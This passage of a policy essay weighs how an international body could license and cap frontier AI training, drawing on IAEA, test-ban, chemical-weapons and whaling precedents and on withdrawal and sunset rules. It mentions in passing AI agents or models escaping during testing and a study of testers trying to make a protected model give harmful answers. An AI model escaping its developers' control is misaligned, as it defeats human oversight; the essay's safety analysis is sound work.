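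IAEA inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Remote monitoring has shown no sign that Iran is repairing the bombed sites, but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that nothing replaces access, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

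Israel began bombing Iran the day after the IAEA board's finding in 2025, and the current war began a day after an IAEA report of renewed activity near bombed sites, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. Iran's envoy has used the timing to argue that Western governments treat the agency as a tool of war, though the timing does not prove that either document caused an attack. Iran now refuses to let inspections resume while it is under American military threat, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Other governments may draw the same conclusion, and they would have similar reasons to worry about an AI inspectorate that listed the locations of data centres.

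In both countries, inspectors noticed that the declarations were wrong before anyone had built a bomb, but governments were slow to act on the information. An AI treaty could avoid some of that delay by making a limited consequence follow automatically from the inspectors' finding. For example, members might have to suspend chip exports to the violator after 30 days unless the council voted against it. Like the Montreal trade limits, the suspension would not require referral to a body where the violator has allies. An exporter could still refuse to comply, but it would be publicly breaking its own obligation.

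### A violation by the United States or China

No international body could force the United States or China to obey. Each can veto Security Council action and retaliate against sanctions, and an attack on either could lead to nuclear war.

The United States and China have both ignored international rulings on matters less important to them than frontier AI. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016, China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

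Economic pressure has occasionally changed US policy when little was at stake. In 2003, after the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products such as Florida oranges that came from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the final ruling. A government that believed a training run would bring it military dominance would accept much greater economic losses than those duties threatened.

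If one power cheats, the realistic penalty is that the other stops complying too. This deters cheating only while both prefer mutual restraint to a race, as in the two-state game described earlier. If either government stops preferring restraint, the body can at best publish its evidence early enough for the other to respond.

When a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes, the government can enforce them itself. Each member can make the treaty's limits part of its criminal law, and American prosecutors or Chinese security officials could then close a site within a day. The international body would tell the government what it had found and report publicly if the government did not act. Most early violations might well be of this kind, since companies have more reason than governments to hide a training run from Washington or Beijing.

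### Four ways to start

The United States and China could begin alone. On 10 November, Bessent described plans for their dialogue to cover the evaluation of models before release, human control, and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). He did not say whether the channel was working. He said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of this limits training. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA before the meeting that she expected no major breakthrough, though a modest agreement could be a foundation. The two countries could fairly easily add an agreement to notify each other of large training runs, because each would learn something in exchange.

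A club of willing states could move faster. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, covers sharing methods for testing advanced models and cooperating on computing infrastructure, but it creates no legal rights or obligations. The FATF shows that a club can grow. It began in 1989 with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories now claim to follow its standards. But its founding members included the United States and the other main financial centres. An AI club without the United States would have the European market and ASML as leverage, but would have to use both against its most important ally.

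A universal treaty would give small states a say and would be the hardest for outsiders to dismiss as a cartel, but it would probably also be the slowest. Renata Dwan and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, have pointed out that the United States and China did not support earlier central safety initiatives, according to Berliner Zeitung. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the same article notes that governments have just extended them to 2028.

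The network of AI safety institutes has technical staff and includes the United States. Its members have tested models together, which gives it a better start than a new secretariat would have. It has no treaty and no power over developers, and China is not a member. Governments could give the institutes some power without a treaty by passing similar national laws. Each institute could then demand access to a model, and the others would accept its findings. A power to order a pause would be a much larger step, and Congress would have to approve it for American developers.

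| Start | First useful task | Leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China core | Notice of incidents and large runs | Each can resume the race | Ends if either thinks it can win |
| Club of willing states | Common tests as a condition of market access | European market, chipmaking machines | Little authority over leading developers |
| Universal treaty | Shared definitions and reporting duties | Legitimacy, later trade limits | Slow, and major powers may stay out |
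| Network of institutes | Joint testing with guaranteed access | National laws | No China, and no power to stop a model |

The network looks like the best place to build testing, and the bilateral channel the best place for warnings between the two main powers. Work on either can proceed without the other. But if a club of countries adopted a binding cap on training compute without the leading developers, the cap would mostly restrain countries that are behind.

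### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

Even after states agree on a treaty's text, its ratification requirements can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Several governments wanted the ban to cover India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. India objected to the list and refused to sign.

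Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force without these nine.

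If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 were enough, the chance of reaching that number would be about 93%.

The treaty has still done some good. Its preparatory organisation runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country has announced a nuclear test since 1998. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

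The test-ban treaty's list gives the United States a veto over whether the treaty takes effect, but other treaties used looser rules. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, including three of five named nuclear powers. The Montreal Protocol needed 11, from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 and took effect 180 days after the 65th. That deadline put pressure on the United States. Its chemical companies had warned that they would lose exports if it stayed out, and if it joined late it would miss the first decisions about staff and inspections. It ratified four days before the convention took effect.

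If an AI treaty took effect only once ratified by countries with a set share of computing power, that share would need to be chosen carefully. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in its sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. On those figures, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and other countries could not meet it without the United States. A threshold that required both countries would have to be above 85%, which would let either one block the treaty.

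Negotiators could avoid the choice by starting the treaty in stages. Testing and incident reporting might begin after 20 ratifications, and the cap on training might take effect only after states with 90% of capacity had joined. The secretariat could hire and train inspectors in the meantime, and early members would not have to restrain their developers while the largest ones carried on.

### A one-year aim

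At Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The older institutions took more than a year to develop.

| Institution | First proposal | Text agreed | In force | At work | Years from proposal to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | First inspections, 1962 | About 9 |
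| Montreal Protocol | Nordic proposal to phase out CFCs, April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Multilateral Fund, 1991 | About 8 |
| Chemical weapons body (OPCW) | Soviet bloc's draft treaty, March 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | First inspections, June 1997 | 25 |

The starting dates are debatable. People proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, for instance, and counting from then would add seven years to the IAEA's total. By the table's dates, even the quickest text took two years and ten months. But Guterres's target is for the framework, and he did not promise a working inspectorate by November 2027.

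Negotiations can be short once the main powers want a result. The final talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986 and lasted nine months, but they followed years of scientific work and an earlier framework convention. The FATF published its first 40 recommendations nine months after the G7 created it, partly because they were not legally binding.

The fastest useful precedent is probably the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days while fallout reached Sweden. States adopted the convention that September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident. Only three states had to join for it to take effect, and it required little of them unless they had an accident that could affect other countries, which they then had to report. A similar agreement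 on escaped AI agents could be ready within Guterres's year, especially since the United States and China already say they want an incident channel. For a licensing body, states would first have to agree on thresholds, inspectors and penalties, and none of the three institutions in the table settled comparable questions that quickly.

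## Keeping the mandate narrow and ending it

Governments may find it easier to give an AI body a power than to take it back. The body's staff will want to keep their jobs, and members that benefit from its decisions can refuse to change the treaty. States therefore need to agree at the start what the body may never do, who can overrule it, and how its limits on AI will end.

### How a narrow body could go wrong

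A body whose mandate is narrow when states agree to it can still fail later. The mandate may widen for respectable reasons. If the body licenses training runs because of concerns about biological weapons, some members will soon ask it to deal with unemployment or propaganda, since it already has inspectors and legal powers. Companies can also capture the body without bribing anyone, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers and may hope to return.

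Inspectors can also leak secrets or serve one government. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December. A treaty can also preserve some countries' lead over others. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids its other members to build any, and India has always refused to join on those terms.

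| Failure | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The remit widens | Decisions rely on harms that the treaty does not mention | A closed list of powers, with a new amendment for each addition |
| Members or companies capture the body | Similar applications wait longer or face harsher conditions depending on who applies | Published waiting times, outside audits, and a delay before staff may join a developer |
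| Secrets leak | Rivals copy an unpublished method, or access logs show unexplained copying | Inspectors collect less, and none can open a sensitive file alone |
| The body preserves a lead | The leader keeps using models that others may not train | The same limits for everyone, including on existing models and state projects |
| The body outlives its purpose | Members renew the limits without new evidence | Expiry dates and reviews by outsiders |

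None of these signs is proof. American applications might pass faster because American companies prepare them better, so an auditor would have to compare cases that differed only in the applicant.

### Powers that a treaty leaves out

In international law, an organisation has only the powers that states have given it. In May 1993, the WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court voted eleven to three not to answer, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

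The last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution is to take all necessary action to attain the organisation's objective, the highest possible level of health for everyone. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects would be the same whether or not the weapons were legal, so the WHO did not need to know whether they were legal to do its work. The Court also reasoned that a specialised agency would have no real boundaries if it could take up any subject that affected its objectives. The assembly's majority vote, though correctly held, could not give the WHO a power that the treaty left out.

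An organisation has powers that its treaty doesn't mention if they are essential to its duties. Judges might find that a power to approve training runs implies a power to demand documents about them. They would probably hesitate to infer a power to censor research, even if the body argued that its cap would fail without that power. The Court quoted an older ruling that an organisation may exercise its functions "to their full extent" where its statute sets no restriction. Drafters can remove some of the doubt by listing prohibited actions as well as permitted ones.

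This rule is weak protection by itself. The WHO case reached the Court only because the WHO asked for an opinion, and a company could not request one if an AI body halted its training run.

### Limits on discretion

European courts have also limited how much judgement an institution may hand to another body. In 1956, the Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged charges under a scrap-metal scheme that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private-law bodies run. The Court of Justice ruled for Meroni in 1958, holding that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion to make policy. The European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) gives two reasons for such limits. Broad delegation could upset the balance of power that the treaties create among institutions, and it could weaken the courts'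 supervision.

In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the doctrine to an emergency power. After the financial crisis, the EU had let its securities regulator, ESMA, restrict short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Britain objected that the power was too broad. The Court upheld it because various conditions limited ESMA's discretion (*Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, 2014). *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014) quotes the judgment as calling the powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". ESMA can act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators have not adequately dealt with. Its measures lapse after three months unless it renews them.

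ESMA still has to decide what counts as a threat, and *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) argues that the judgment made the Meroni doctrine more flexible. An AI treaty could similarly let the body halt a training run if a test result passed a listed level and the national regulator had failed to act. A power to halt any run with "unacceptable" risk would be much closer to what the Court rejected in 1958. Because a precise list may omit the danger that appears, states might add a general emergency power limited to short pauses.

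These limits work only if somebody can enforce them. The treaty could create a small court open to developers as well as states, with security-cleared judges who can see secret evidence. The judges should check whether the body had evidence, followed its procedure and treated similar cases alike. They should not decide for themselves how dangerous a model is, because that would make them the regulator. The body would need to give written reasons for its decisions so that the court could review them, and it could put sensitive details in an annex that only the court and the parties see.

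A fixed budget also limits what the body can do. With money for 65 staff, the lowest of the earlier estimates, it could not supervise thousands of small models, even if its lawyers read the treaty broadly. The budget should run for several years, so that a large contributor cannot punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money. Funding the body through application fees would be riskier, because it could raise its income by requiring more licences.

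A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless states renew it. The treaty that created the High Authority expired as planned in July 2002, after 50 years, but much of the regulation continued because the EU's other institutions had taken over most of the work long before. States that want a power to end should specify that no successor may inherit it without a new treaty.

### The whaling moratorium

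The International Whaling Commission was set up in 1946 to conserve whale stocks and allow the orderly development of the whaling industry. It sets catch limits in a document called the Schedule, which members can change by a three-quarters majority. A country that objects in time is exempt from the change.

In 1972, a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, but proposals in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) were voted down that year and in each of the next two. From 1979, many countries that had never hunted whales joined the IWC, and the majority shifted, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. In 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required the commission to assess the effects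 on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits.

The scientists had struggled to recommend catch limits because their data were too uncertain for the method they were using. After the vote, they spent more than eight years developing a safer one. *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted the new method's specification in 1992. But the IWC wanted an inspection system before any commercial hunting resumed, and members argued for over a decade about observers, vessel tracking, DNA records and costs. In 2005, a Japanese plan to lift the moratorium failed by 23 votes to 29. The working group declared an impasse the following year, according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*.

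In September 2018, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 40 to 27, with 4 abstentions, for a declaration reaffirming the moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling and letting a simple majority change the Schedule, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but the plan failed. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

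The moratorium on commercial whaling is now 40 years old. Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling on the last day of this autumn's meeting in Hobart (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). It had withdrawn similar texts in 2022 and 2024. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required majority (taz, *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*). Neither side can get the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules, so the rules remain as the last large majority set them.

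Japan regards this as mandate drift. In its withdrawal statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) said members had ignored the convention's aim of developing the whaling industry, even though some whale stocks were abundant. It also accused the IWC of missing the 1990 deadline for properly considering changes to the moratorium.

Supporters of the moratorium see it as a justified adaptation. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), the declaration that Japan opposed, says that the IWC's role has evolved through more than a hundred conservation resolutions, along with changes in science and international law. A text published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization mentions the growth of whale watching, concern about cruelty, and widespread doubt that anyone can regulate commercial whaling effectively. That doubt had some basis, because the Soviet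 Union had hidden huge illegal catches from the IWC for decades.

Japan's case is weakest on the deadline, because the text required members to assess the ban's effects and consider changing it, but not to lift it. Its case is stronger on what happened once scientists had a safe method for setting catch limits. Some governments now oppose commercial whaling in principle and would vote against it however many whales there were. The moratorium looks like a reasonable response in 1982 to failed catch limits, but by 2018 the majority was pursuing a different purpose.

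The legal limits described above would not have prevented this, because the IWC's power to set catch limits included setting them at zero. A cap on training compute could change purpose in the same way if states adopted it for safety and later kept it to protect jobs. To reduce that risk, the treaty would have to state which dangers justify the cap and what happens if members miss a review.

The IWC also shows how states can gain control of an international body by recruiting members. Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* accuses Japan of giving poorer countries aid in return for votes, which Japan has denied. The anti-whaling majority had also depended on new members. An AI body that gave each state one vote would be open to the same tactic, so its treaty might make new members wait several years before voting on thresholds.

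### When to relax the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a cap on training compute should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement like the one by Scher and colleagues, and that a state that breaks it mainly loses reputation. A "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and a "termination condition" ends the agreement.

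Finke surveyed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them specifies a goal that would end the whole treaty once achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

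A good condition, in Finke's view, has four properties. It should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it on paper. States should be able to verify it, it should preserve their sovereignty by leaving them a way out, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven candidates:

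| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
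| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. As Finke acknowledges, somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately, and a period without incidents under the cap would provide little evidence about larger models.

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give states time to learn, but a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and refuse the extension. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades.

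### A date, a finding or a vote

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the mandate could end while the danger remains. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years and has now expired. If AI developers expected a compute cap to end on a known date, they would also buy chips and prepare large training runs in advance.

A safety finding would follow the evidence more closely, if experts could make one reliably. Finke cites a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developer opening the challenge to the public. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof would have raised the cap too early. Experts may also face pressure from both sides, since companies would gain from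 a higher cap and the body's staff might lose their jobs.

When states vote on renewing a cap, the result depends heavily on what happens if they disagree. Suppose the United States and China vote every two years, and each independently has a 90% chance of wanting to keep the cap at each vote. If renewal needs both states' support, the cap has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving five votes. If the cap continues until both agree to end it, the chance is about 95% (0.99⁵). The second rule also makes it harder to end a cap that is no longer needed, and a frustrated state might leave instead.

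Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reviewed it in 1995, 25 years after it took effect, and extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons then lost the chance to make a later renewal conditional on the nuclear powers disarming.

Combining these approaches would avoid some of their problems. Outside experts could report every two years on the conditions named in the treaty. A favourable report would raise the threshold by a fixed factor unless two thirds of members objected, and an unfavourable one would leave it unchanged. The factor should be small, because an increase is hard to undo. A final expiry date, perhaps after 15 years, would make governments decide again whether they wanted the body.

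### Leaving with the chips

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events, though Finke gives the period as six months. The member decides for itself whether its reasons qualify, so the notice mainly gives other governments time to respond, as they tried to do after North Korea's announcements.

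For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to match the signatories. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time the site was ready.

The same notice period seems to offer less protection if the departing state is the threat. A state with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, more than 300 times the limit in MIRI's ban. The treaty would still prohibit this until the notice expired, but a government that had decided to leave might ignore it. Even a government that complied until then could gather chips and prepare data during the notice period, start training the day after it ended, and reach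 10²⁶ FLOP 29 days later.

A longer cap could also lead to a larger jump when a state left. If training methods still improved threefold a year, the same chips could do the work of 243 times as many after five years. A cap would probably slow that progress, and research restrictions would slow it further, but neither would stop countries from accumulating chips for permitted uses.

An AI treaty could require a full count of a state's chips, continuous inspection and an immediate halt to chip deliveries as soon as the state gives notice of withdrawal. It could also require chips bought under the treaty to stay under inspection after the buyer leaves. In 2009, the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to demand a right to take back equipment from states that left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government could refuse to hand over the chips or expel the inspectors, but other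 members would then know to act before the notice period ended.

### Too narrow to work, or too powerful to trust

A body that only counts training compute would miss distilled models, heavy use of compute at run time, and models that escape during testing. Each gap would be a good reason to widen its mandate, but it could take years for every state to ratify an amendment. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may therefore want the body to have broad powers from the start.

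Opponents fear that broad powers could help a government or company dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the current AI race creates more. Their comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is with and without the agreement, and on whether a council of two governments would use its powers only for safety.

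States could reduce the conflict by giving the body broader authority to inspect than to issue orders. It might inspect internal deployment and study new training methods, but stop only the training runs and models described in the treaty. This would expose more secrets, but anyone who captured the body would gain much less control over other people's work. Inspectors could also warn governments about a gap in the treaty before states agreed to close it.

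The body could not force the United States or China to obey, which gives them an extra protection that smaller countries lack. If the two powers agreed to keep everyone else behind, they could use export controls and the body's own rules, while their companies kept the strongest existing models. Equal limits, access to a court and an expiry date would therefore matter most to the countries with the least influence over the treaty's text.
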